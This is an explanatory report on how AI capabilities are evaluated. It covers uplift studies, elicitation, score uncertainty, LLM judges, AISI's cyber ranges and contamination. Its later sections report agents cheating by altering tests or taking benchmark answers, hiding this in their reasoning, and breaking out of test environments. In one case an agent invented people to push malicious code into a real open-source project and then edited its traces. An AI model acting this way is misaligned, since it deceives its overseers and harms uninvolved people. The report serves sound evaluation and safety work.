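AISI ran a comparison of this kind on protocols for viral recovery, a laboratory procedure for producing live virus. Non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as people who used the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the control group had succeeded, the success rate with AI would be about 54%, and if only 2% had succeeded, it would be about 9%. A government would probably react differently to these two cases, so a report should give the success rates as well as the ratio.

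The number of volunteers depends on how small a difference the researchers want to be able to detect. A common approximation for the number needed in each group is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates. The constant 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. To detect a rise from 20% to 54%, researchers need about 28 people in each group, but for a rise from 20% to 30% they need about 290. A small study that finds no uplift may therefore have missed a moderate amount of it.

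The choice of which outcome to measure is just as important. A person who can write a feasible protocol for producing a virus may still fail to produce it in the lab. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so they have to use a harmless substitute or assess only the written plan. It is also becoming harder to keep the control group from using AI, since ordinary search engines now give AI-written answers. And if a study takes months, the developer may have replaced the model by the time the results are ready.

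Government guidance on these studies is at an early stage. On 24 November 2026 the American centre released a draft, SP 2400-801, and opened it to comments until 22 February 2027 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). The draft follows up on NIST's promise, made with AI 800-2, to write voluntary guidelines for further types of evaluation. Evaluators should treat it as a proposal until NIST has dealt with the comments.

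### Getting a model's best performance

A model's score depends partly on how well the testers use the model. They can reword the instructions, let it reason longer, or give it a better scaffold, which is the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps. On SWE-bench, a public benchmark of software problems, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024, according to the Trends Report. Testers who skip this work may report that a model can't do something that a patient user could get it to do.

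They can also try too hard. If testers adjust their instructions until a model does well on 100 particular tasks, some of the improvement will apply only to those tasks. The Network considers this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends splitting the tasks into three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks, for trying things out by hand
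- a tuning set of 70–80% of the tasks, for improving the instructions and settings
- an evaluation set of 20–30%, which the testers do not look at until they have finished tuning

With 100 tasks, this could mean 3 for exploration, 75 for tuning and 22 for the final score. Each of the 22 would be worth about 4.5 percentage points, so the final score would be coarse. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says a large collection of tasks doesn't need as large a share for tuning.

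Elicitation can conflict with fairness between models. The same instructions may work well for one model and poorly for another, so a comparison that holds them constant may mostly measure which model they suit. The Network addresses this by keeping the grading identical in every comparison but letting the instructions and settings vary when the aim is to find out what each model can do. A company choosing a product may prefer to hold the instructions and settings constant too, because it will not rewrite its instructions for every supplier.

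Testers should also record whether the safeguards were on and which company's servers ran the model. Hosts can set different input length limits for the same model, or run a compressed version that performs worse. The Network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores, since a large gap may mean the testers have a degraded copy.

### Scoring and reporting

When a task has one correct answer, a short program can score it. For open-ended answers, institutes increasingly use another language model as a judge that follows a written marking scheme. The Network advises institutes to compare a representative sample of the judge's marks with human marks, and to consider using several judges.

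How testers combine repeated attempts can change a result more than the choice of judge. A model that solves a hacking task in one attempt out of five has an average score of 20%, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The 89% figure is more relevant to a criminal who can keep trying unnoticed, while the average is more relevant to a company that needs the model to work every time. In a comment on AI 800-2, researchers at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, argued that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy, because accuracy alone is not enough to characterise how a system behaves. For instance, two models could both average 60% even if one always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and the other solves each task only some of the time.

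The Network recommends small trial runs to catch mistakes before a full run. Testers should keep complete logs of what the model and the judge wrote, along with the model version and all the settings, and should read some of the logs themselves, especially those of failed runs. The logs can reveal whether a model failed because it misread an instruction or put its answer in the wrong format, and whether it cheated.

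The final report should state what the testers tried to measure, how they measured it and how uncertain the result is. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (The Box Commons, 2026) notes that, for agents, AI 800-2 also covers budgets for tokens, time and money and the conditions for ending a run. The Box Commons also asks NIST to consider readers without technical training, because insurers and regulators increasingly use evaluation results.

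The Network also regards preregistration as best practice. Evaluators write down and approve their planned experiments and a draft of the report before they start work on the model. This makes it harder to choose a flattering or alarming analysis afterwards.

### AISI's simulated company networks

One of AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network in which the designers planted weaknesses. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations, according to the institute's publications list. Tests that the best models can complete are little use for telling them apart, so AISI built harder ones.

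The hardest cyber range so far is Zero Energy, which AISI spent five months building with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate corporate, management and research networks, with protections that include encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated computer for administrators. The designers did not deliberately include a route to the target. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route either. The model starts on a machine connected to the network but has no login details. It succeeds only if it obtains a credential that gives administrative control of the research network, so the scoring is pass or fail.

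Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two had. The number of runs comes from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
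|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. If the medians are typical, all 23 successful runs cost around $7,000, probably far less than the five months of building cost. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Twelve 15-hour runs would take more than a week one after another, so AISI must have run several at once.

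The result is strong evidence that these models can find their own way through a defended network. AISI had committed itself to a forecast that turned out wrong, which makes it hard to argue that it designed the test to produce an alarming result. But the test differed from a real attack in several ways that AISI listed:

- The models' cyber safeguards were off.
- Automated protection was running on the machines, but no security team was watching or responding.
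- One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.
- A wrongly configured router let the models reach internal systems from the start, without first breaking into the machines that face outwards.

The range was meant to test a whole attack from the outside, but because of the router error, its results show only what a model can do once it has a foothold. The next version will have one starting position outside the network and one inside, so AISI can measure the two stages separately.

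The largest gap in the evidence is the test's lack of a security team. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results do not show that AI can evade a capable security team or reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Real networks often contain old machines that nobody has updated for years, and Zero Energy had none. Diario TI reports that Haigh expects open-weight models to reach this level of ability during 2027. Users can remove safeguards from these models, so a test without safeguards is a reasonable preview of what defenders will face.

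Other tests show the same progress as more gradual. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, found that average success on attack scenarios rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. On Irregular's hard challenges, which use real software and hardware, success rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any in the top "elite" category. Results on Zero Energy went from no successes to all successes partly because the test has a single pass mark. Such a test is good for showing that models have reached a threshold, but a benchmark with graded difficulty is better for measuring how much they have improved.

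AISI also had to keep the attacks inside the simulation. In the summer of 2026 it compared two ranges, using seven models and 122 runs, and gave the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, agents used that access to act against real people and organisations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then restricted internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened. The Zero Energy runs had no internet access, which was safer but less realistic and may have made the task harder. American agencies have since advised evaluators to expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in the evaluators' controls, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

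### How the computing budget changes the result

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an agent uses more of them the longer it works. Evaluators usually cap the number to control costs. A run that reaches the cap counts as a failure, even if the model was close to succeeding.

In its April tests, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. Runs for two much older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, went up to only 10 million tokens.

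The Zero Energy figures show roughly how much a token cap can affect results. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. With a cap of 50 million, at least half of its 12 successes would have been failures. Its fastest run cost about $50, or about 22 million tokens at the same average price per token. With a cap of 10 million, the model would probably have scored zero, like GPT-5.6 Sol, and AISI might have reported that its forecast was holding up. This is an estimate, since a model told that its token budget is small may use fewer tokens.

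Runs with the same token cap can also differ widely in cost. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts AISI's cost for a 100-million-token range run at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, a criminal could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model. Comparing the two at equal token counts may therefore understate the risk from the cheaper model, although extra attempts help little if a model lacks the necessary skill.

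Budgets also affect estimates of how fast models are improving. The Trends Report measured cyber tasks by how long a human expert would need to complete them, and estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Task length grows 2.8-fold in a year at the older rate and 5.9-fold at the newer one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

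AISI made the February estimate with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, about 3% of what GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used. The tasks behind the estimate are much narrower than an attack on a whole network, so they need fewer tokens. But AISI studied such caps in the summer of 2026 and found that raising them changed how difficult a task agents could solve and how fast frontier capabilities appeared to improve.

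## How certain a test score is

An institute will rarely get exactly the same score twice, even if it keeps the token cap, the instructions and the grading the same. A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, and a different set of tasks would have been a little easier or harder. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from AISI, observes that most evaluation reports still give a single percentage with no measure of its uncertainty.

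### What one percentage can mean

Suppose a model answers 70% of 200 questions about network security correctly. An institute may only want to know how well the model does on these 200 questions, perhaps because it uses the same set to check every update. More often it wants to know how well the model would do on all the similar questions that could have been in the set. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first **benchmark accuracy** and the second **generalized accuracy**. The best estimate of both is 70%, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is less certain.

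The difference comes from two kinds of variation. **Between-question variance** measures how much the model's chance of success differs from one question to another. **Within-question variance** measures how much its results vary over repeated attempts at the same question. A model that always solves the same 60 questions out of 100 has only between-question variance, while a model with a 60% chance on every question has only within-question variance. For right-or-wrong scores, the two add up to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. At a 70% success rate the total is 0.21, which might be 0.15 between questions and 0.06 within them.

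The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the value it estimates. With n questions and k attempts at each, the squared standard errors are:

- generalized accuracy: (between-question variance + within-question variance ÷ k) ÷ n
- benchmark accuracy: (within-question variance ÷ k) ÷ n

The formula for benchmark accuracy leaves out the between-question variance because the institute is not drawing conclusions about any other questions. For the 200 questions, the formulas give these standard errors in percentage points:

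| Attempts per question | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Unlimited | 2.7 | 0 |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the score. With ten attempts per question, the institute could report a score of 70%, give or take 1.1 points, for these 200 questions. For questions of this kind in general, the margin would widen to 5.5 points.

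One attempt at each of 2,000 questions takes as many runs as ten attempts at each of 200, but it would bring the standard error for generalized accuracy down to 1.0 point. New questions are therefore much more useful than repeats, although they are harder to get if scarce experts have to write them. Testers still need at least two attempts at some questions to measure how much of the variation is within questions.

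*Beyond the Singular* (2025) reports real results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on more than 12,000 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The standard error was 0.45 points with one answer per question and 0.39 with many, almost the same proportional fall as in the example.

Evaluators often calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √n. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, this method is valid for generalized accuracy but overstates the uncertainty of benchmark accuracy. With one attempt at each of the 200 questions, the method would give a standard error of 3.2 points for both. NIST also notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could then truthfully advertise that its model scored higher on a benchmark without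 having shown that the model is better at the subject.

Even the wider interval may be too narrow. It is calculated as if the questions were a random sample of their kind, but question writers write about what they know and may prefer questions that are easy to grade.

The limits are clearest when a test has only one task. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the Zero Energy network. If the runs were independent, the model's true success rate on that network is very probably above 78%. But for claims about hardened networks in general, this is a sample of one. More runs on Zero Energy would not help, because nobody can estimate how much success varies between networks from a single network.

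### Related questions and paired comparisons

The formulas also assume that the questions are independent. Reading tests often break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage, since a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Suppose the 200 questions came in 40 groups of five, and scores within a group had a correlation of 0.3. The squared standard error for generalized accuracy would be multiplied by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2. With one attempt per question, the standard error would rise from 3.2 to 4.8 points, the same as for a test with about 91 independent questions.

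Translation also creates groups of this kind. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), members of the Network translated 156 tasks for AI agents into eight languages, which produced about 1,200 tasks. Counting these as 1,200 independent tasks would greatly overstate the precision of an overall score.

An evaluator can compare two models more precisely when both answer the same questions. Suppose model A solves 140 of 200 questions (70%) and model B solves 150 (75%). If the evaluator treats the scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 4.5 points, so B's 5-point lead could easily be luck. But suppose both models solved 135 of the questions, only A solved another 5, and only B solved another 15. The models then disagree on 20 questions, or 10%. The squared standard error of the difference is (0.10 − 0.05²) ÷ 200, which gives a standard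 error of 2.2 points and an interval from about 0.7 to 9.3 points, so B is probably better.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents the software package evalstats, recommends paired comparisons for this reason. The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

### Hierarchical models

Evaluation data usually have several levels, such as attempts at a task, tasks in a subject, and subjects in a benchmark. A hierarchical statistical model estimates success rates at all these levels together. If a subject has few results, the model moves that subject's estimate towards the average of the others, which statisticians call partial pooling.

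For example, an AI model might solve about half the tasks in most areas of hacking but three of the four in cryptography. Four tasks are too few to justify an estimate of 75%. If true success rates typically differ between areas by about 14 points (a variance of 0.02), and single results have a variance of 0.25, the cryptography result gets a weight of 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.25 ÷ 4), or 0.24. The estimate is therefore 50% + 0.24 × 25 points, or 56%. If the model had solved 30 of 40 cryptography tasks, the weight would be 0.76 and the estimate 69%.

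HiBayES is AISI's free software for fitting such models. It uses Bayesian statistics, in which evaluators state which success rates they consider plausible and then update these assumptions with the data. Luettgau and colleagues designed it to work even with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, because a single attempt at some agent tasks can cost hundreds of dollars.

In one HiBayES example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average across all the questions is about 78%, mostly because the reasoning set is larger. HiBayES estimated the overall score at roughly 66%, midway between the two subject scores, with a wide uncertainty interval. An evaluator could get the same midpoint by averaging the two subject scores, but would still need a good way to calculate the uncertainty.

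The researchers also tested several models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 agent tasks, with ten attempts at each task. On most tasks, a model either passed all ten attempts or failed all ten. If an evaluator treated the 1,650 attempts as independent, a score of 50% would appear to have a standard error of 1.2 points. If every task were all-or-nothing, there would be only 165 independent results, and the standard error would be 3.9 points. The researchers therefore recommend a version of the statistical model that gives each task its own success probability.

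Keller and colleagues use a related technique, generalized linear mixed models, on results from 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods but required more assumptions about the data. It also estimates how difficult each question is for the models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. People and models may find different questions hard, or some of the labels may be wrong.

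The rules Luettgau and colleagues suggest for comparing two models are less convincing than HiBayES itself. Under these rules, the models differ if their intervals do not overlap, and perform equally well if one interval lies entirely inside the other. But the intervals for models A and B above overlap even though the paired comparison favours B. A model tested on very few tasks may also have an interval wide enough to contain the other model's, which would indicate too little data, not equal ability. A better test of equality is whether the whole interval for the difference falls inside a margin the evaluators chose beforehand, such as 2 points either way.

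### When to stop testing

Evaluators usually fix the number of attempts in advance, so they keep repeating easy cases long after the result is clear. Stopping early can save money, but a tester who checks the score after every answer and stops when it looks good will tend to report scores that are too high.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, an AISI tool that uses the width of the interval around a score to determine when to stop testing. In the paper's main experiment, the target was a 97% interval no more than 5 points wide. With the 200 questions above, an estimate of generalized accuracy could never reach this target, because the interval would still be about 12 points wide after unlimited repeats. The tool therefore has a second rule, which ends testing when the interval has almost stopped narrowing.

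Testers need more attempts to detect rare successes. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts at a dangerous task, there is a 61% chance that 50 attempts will all fail, and testers need about 300 attempts to bring this chance down to 5%. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so testing continues for longer.

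Pilditch tried the tool in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten attempts per item. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts. The shortened runs changed the score by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 points at most. The savings are large partly because the tests started with so many attempts, since going from ten attempts per item to one saves 90% without any special software. Pilditch acknowledges that the tool would save less on leaner tests.

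In a simulation of right-or-wrong scoring, the reported intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time, instead of the intended 94%. The tool also needs the questions in random order, because otherwise an early run of easy ones could end the test too soon.

UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends that evaluators first try the tool on finished tests, then in a "shadow mode" that reports when it would have stopped a test but lets the test continue. The compute saved by stopping early may be most useful for raising token caps, since more attempts under a low cap only give a more precise estimate of a score that is too low.

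*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, 2026) reports a similar saving, an 80% cut in computing costs on a leaderboard for models that process images and text, with a tolerance of 2.5 points in the interval's width.

### When a model does the scoring

All these calculations assume the grades are correct. If a language model does the grading, its mistakes can shift the score in one direction, and adding more questions will not remove the shift.

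In the exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, two language models and human annotators judged whether AI agents had behaved safely when faced with fraud or the risk of leaking private information. Depending on the language, one model disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient than the humans. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the models classified this as harmless. Some models also passed agents that had started on a malicious request before pausing to ask for clarification.

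Errors by the judges don't explain all of this disagreement, because the human annotators sometimes disagreed with each other too. For instance, they debated whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

A lenient judge can make an agent seem safer than it is. For example, if an agent behaves safely in 46% of tasks, and a judge passes 95% of the safe responses but also 25% of the unsafe ones, the reported pass rate would be 0.46 × 95% + 0.54 × 25%, or about 57%. The judge would disagree with accurate human graders in only 16% of cases, near the bottom of the range in the joint exercise, but the score would still be 11 points too high. Averaging several judges would not help much if they were all lenient.

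A better remedy is to have people grade a random sample of the responses, measure the judge's average error on that sample, and subtract it from the judge's overall score. The evalstats package offers such a correction and requires at least 15 human grades. Suppose people grade 100 responses and the judge alone grades 1,000 others. The corrected score would be about 46%, with a standard error of 4.1 points. The 100 human grades alone would have given a standard error of 5.0 points, so adding the judge's 1,000 grades reduced the error only as much as about 46 more human grades would have. A more accurate judge would save more work.

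### Why institutes get different scores for the same model

The most direct evidence on this comes from the Network's first joint exercise, in the autumn of 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions:

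| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, the institutes shared their code and logs and traced the gap to different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and different ways of extracting the final answer from its text. If a program cuts the model off too early or fails to find the answer, it marks a correct solution as wrong.

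None of the institutes made a mistake on SQuAD2.0, but they prompted the model differently. The US institute asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, while the other two used basic instructions. The American and British scores differ by 9.4 points, about 19 times the standard error implied by their published margins. Those margins cover only the variation an institute would see if it repeated its own test, not the effect of its choices in designing the test. The institutes concluded that reporting scores across several prompting strategies gives a fuller picture of the model.

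The Network published the results of the third exercise in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Members divided up the work and did not repeat each other's tests. The cyber part still helps explain disagreements, because AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia deliberately varied the settings. They gave two open-weight models, E and F, a total of 119 hacking tasks from two benchmarks.

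The choice of benchmark made the largest difference. Changing the instructions or removing one tool had no clear effect. Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected only one model. On the easier benchmark, model E's average score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while model F was largely unaffected, probably because its other settings limited the randomness. Two institutes could therefore disagree about model E only because they had chosen different temperatures.

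Doubling the token cap from 2.5 million to 5 million added almost no successes, unlike in AISI's later tests of stronger models. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off, as the formula for generalized accuracy predicts.

Faults in the test environment were another source of error. One task told the models to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which made four of ten attempts fail. In another, the test machine could not reach an online file that opened normally in a browser, and both models failed all ten attempts. These 14 failures amount to 1.8 percentage points on a benchmark of 79 tasks with ten attempts each. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of model F's failures and 13% of model E's, although Seah and colleagues note that the tasks were still solvable by other routes. An institute that had repaired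 its environment could have reported a higher score for the same model than one that had not, and neither institute's confidence interval would have accounted for these faults.

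## What can make a test result misleading

A precise score can still lead to the wrong conclusion, because a confidence interval cannot reveal faulty tasks or several other problems. Validity is the evaluators' term for how well a score supports the conclusion that people draw from it. A model will score above its real ability if it has seen the questions before or cheats, and below it if the testers use it badly or it holds back on purpose. If the model recognises that it is being tested, the testers may learn little about what it would do elsewhere.

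### Test questions seen in training

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of internet text, which includes many public benchmarks and discussions of their answers. A model can then repeat an answer that it could not have worked out, a problem known as contamination. Suppose a model can solve half of all questions on a subject but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will get that fifth right, plus half of the rest, and score 60% instead of 50%.

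Outside testers can rarely search the training data, so they look for indirect signs that the model has already seen the test questions. They can show the model the first half of a question and see whether it completes the second half word for word. They can also write new questions on the same subject. If the model solves 80% of 200 public questions and 65% of 200 new ones, the gap of 15 points is more than three times its standard error of 4.4 points. The new questions may be harder, though, so the testers should also compare the difficulty of the two sets by giving both to people, or to an older model whose training ended before the public set was published.

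It is hard to say how common contamination is without seeing the training data. Max Fenkell of Scale, the company behind the chemistry benchmark DualChem, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Scale stands to benefit from this view because it makes new tests, but it also acted on it by withholding DualChem's data.

NIST has built a programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), around secret test data. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports its launch on 27 July 2026. Participation is voluntary. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) says that data providers contribute test material and developers have their models assessed on data new to the models. The first three tasks all involve analysing images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans four phases and will accept very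 few outside tests and models in the first, while it refines its procedures. An institute could use the same arrangement to test for dangerous capabilities.

Keeping test questions secret makes errors harder to find. In the Network's first joint exercise, the institutes found out why their GSM8K scores differed by comparing code and logs. A developer whose model does badly on a secret test cannot check in the same way whether the answer key is wrong. The questions may not stay secret, because a developer could record them when testers send them to a model on its servers. The testers therefore need either the developer's promise not to record them or a copy of the model to run themselves. An evaluator could be somewhat more open by letting a second institute inspect the questions and by publishing each set once it has a replacement.

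### Weak elicitation

Even with fresh questions, a low score may reflect the testers' computing budget more than the model's ability. In July 2026, AISI warned that people should always interpret a model's cyber risk in light of the computing budget behind the estimate (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). Help Net Security reported that in AISI's work on the length of tasks that models can complete, removing the token cap would have raised success rates too high for the researchers to calculate that length reliably.

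Testers can detect this problem by increasing the budget in steps. If a model solves 20% of tasks with 1 million tokens, 35% with 10 million and 50% with 100 million, they have not found its limit. If it solves 48%, 50% and 50% at those budgets, they have probably found the limit for that set of tools and instructions, although a better scaffold might still raise it. Low budgets distort results more often for some models than for others. More tokens helped Mythos Preview, for example, but hardly helped the models in the Network's third exercise.

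A report that gives scores at several budgets is more useful than one with a single score, because readers can judge which budget a real attacker could afford. But testing at several budgets costs more, and outside testers often have little time with a model before its release. AISI acknowledged in the same July briefing that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive."

### Cheating on the task

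Agents have many more ways to cheat than models that only answer questions. NIST notes that an agent that can run code or use the internet may solve a task in a way the evaluator did not intend. It cites researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who saw models raise their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code. In July 2026, according to The Indian Express, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had exploited weaknesses in their test environment and taken benchmark answers from Hugging Face, an AI development platform. Taking answers affects the score in the same way as contamination, except that the model finds them during the test.

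AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the same month, is the most systematic count of cheating that an institute has published. In AISI's cyber tasks, a model has to find a hidden sequence of characters by attacking a simulated system, within set rules. AISI counted a model as cheating if it broke those rules or went outside the task's scope to reach the goal by a shortcut, with or without intent to deceive. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

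Another language model, the monitor, read the full record of each run and labelled any cheating. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and measured how many known cases it missed. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for the five models:

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
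| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The monitor can miss cases, so AISI treats these rates as lower bounds. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4 is about 11% to 17%, and it would be wider if many runs were repeats of the same tasks. If AISI ran the other models about as often, the differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. AISI saw no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and suspects that training methods matter more, but five models from two developers are too few to settle this.

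The cheating rates count attempts, many of which fail. If all 67 of GPT-5.4's attempts had succeeded unnoticed, they would have raised its score by at most 14 points. AISI's staff read the transcripts behind every capability result it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge no cheating has gone undetected. This review probably catches clumsy cheating, but reviewers would also be likely to miss skilful cheating.

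When asked, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable as evidence. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because it decides when to reason in writing, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the cheating in 40% of its cases. AISI could not do this analysis for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

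The best defences against cheating are tasks with fewer shortcuts and a close reading of what the agent did. CAISI built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating, and AISI has released a tool called Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. When testers find cheating, counting the run as a failure is safer than counting it as a success, but the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. It is better to close the shortcut and repeat the run.

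Testers should also make sure the task has a solution. In one case AISI accidentally made a task impossible to solve, and the model tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure from an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

### AISI's incident of July 2026

AISI found a more serious case a week after it published the cheating study. On 28 July, while AISI was comparing its two cyber ranges, its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, says that staff ended all the runs within about an hour and then reviewed all 122. In ten of them, agents had acted against real people and organisations a total of 19 times. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

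Most of the activity came from one Mythos 5 agent, which tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure a maintainer, and when someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

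Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, but this is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages for others working on the same task, and later agents found and used what it left. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents open internet access. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. The mistake cannot fully explain these actions, since agents also took them in some runs with correct instructions.

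AISI accepted part of the blame. It had considered internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Nobody was monitoring the runs live, and the instructions did not forbid deceiving outsiders.

AISI paused its cyber evaluations and promised that, before resuming them, it would restrict internet access, add live monitoring that can flag or block an action, and review how it designs tests. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, said that detecting problems after the fact would not be enough. The NCSC helped with the work, and on 1 October AISI announced that it had made the changes and could resume most of its evaluations. It described this as the first phase of the work.

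Other testers had similar trouble. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and broken into the systems of real organisations. This rate is far lower than AISI's, but AISI had deliberately opened its environments, whereas these were supposed to be closed. Anthropic paused outside testing and resumed it on 31 August with conditions. Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that organisations testing its models with reduced cyber safeguards must now isolate the models, without internet access by default, and monitor them throughout. US agencies have since issued guidance on such incidents too. Anthropic's precautions are sensible, but they also mean that a developer now decides some of the conditions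 under which outsiders test its product.

Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, argued that the incident showed the value of testing. He had a point, since AISI saw behaviour it had not seen before and told the public. But the people the agents targeted had not agreed to take part, and AISI might have learned much the same from a simulated internet. By late September AISI was studying this behaviour in simulations, where GPT-6 Astra carried out such unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

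### Recognising a test

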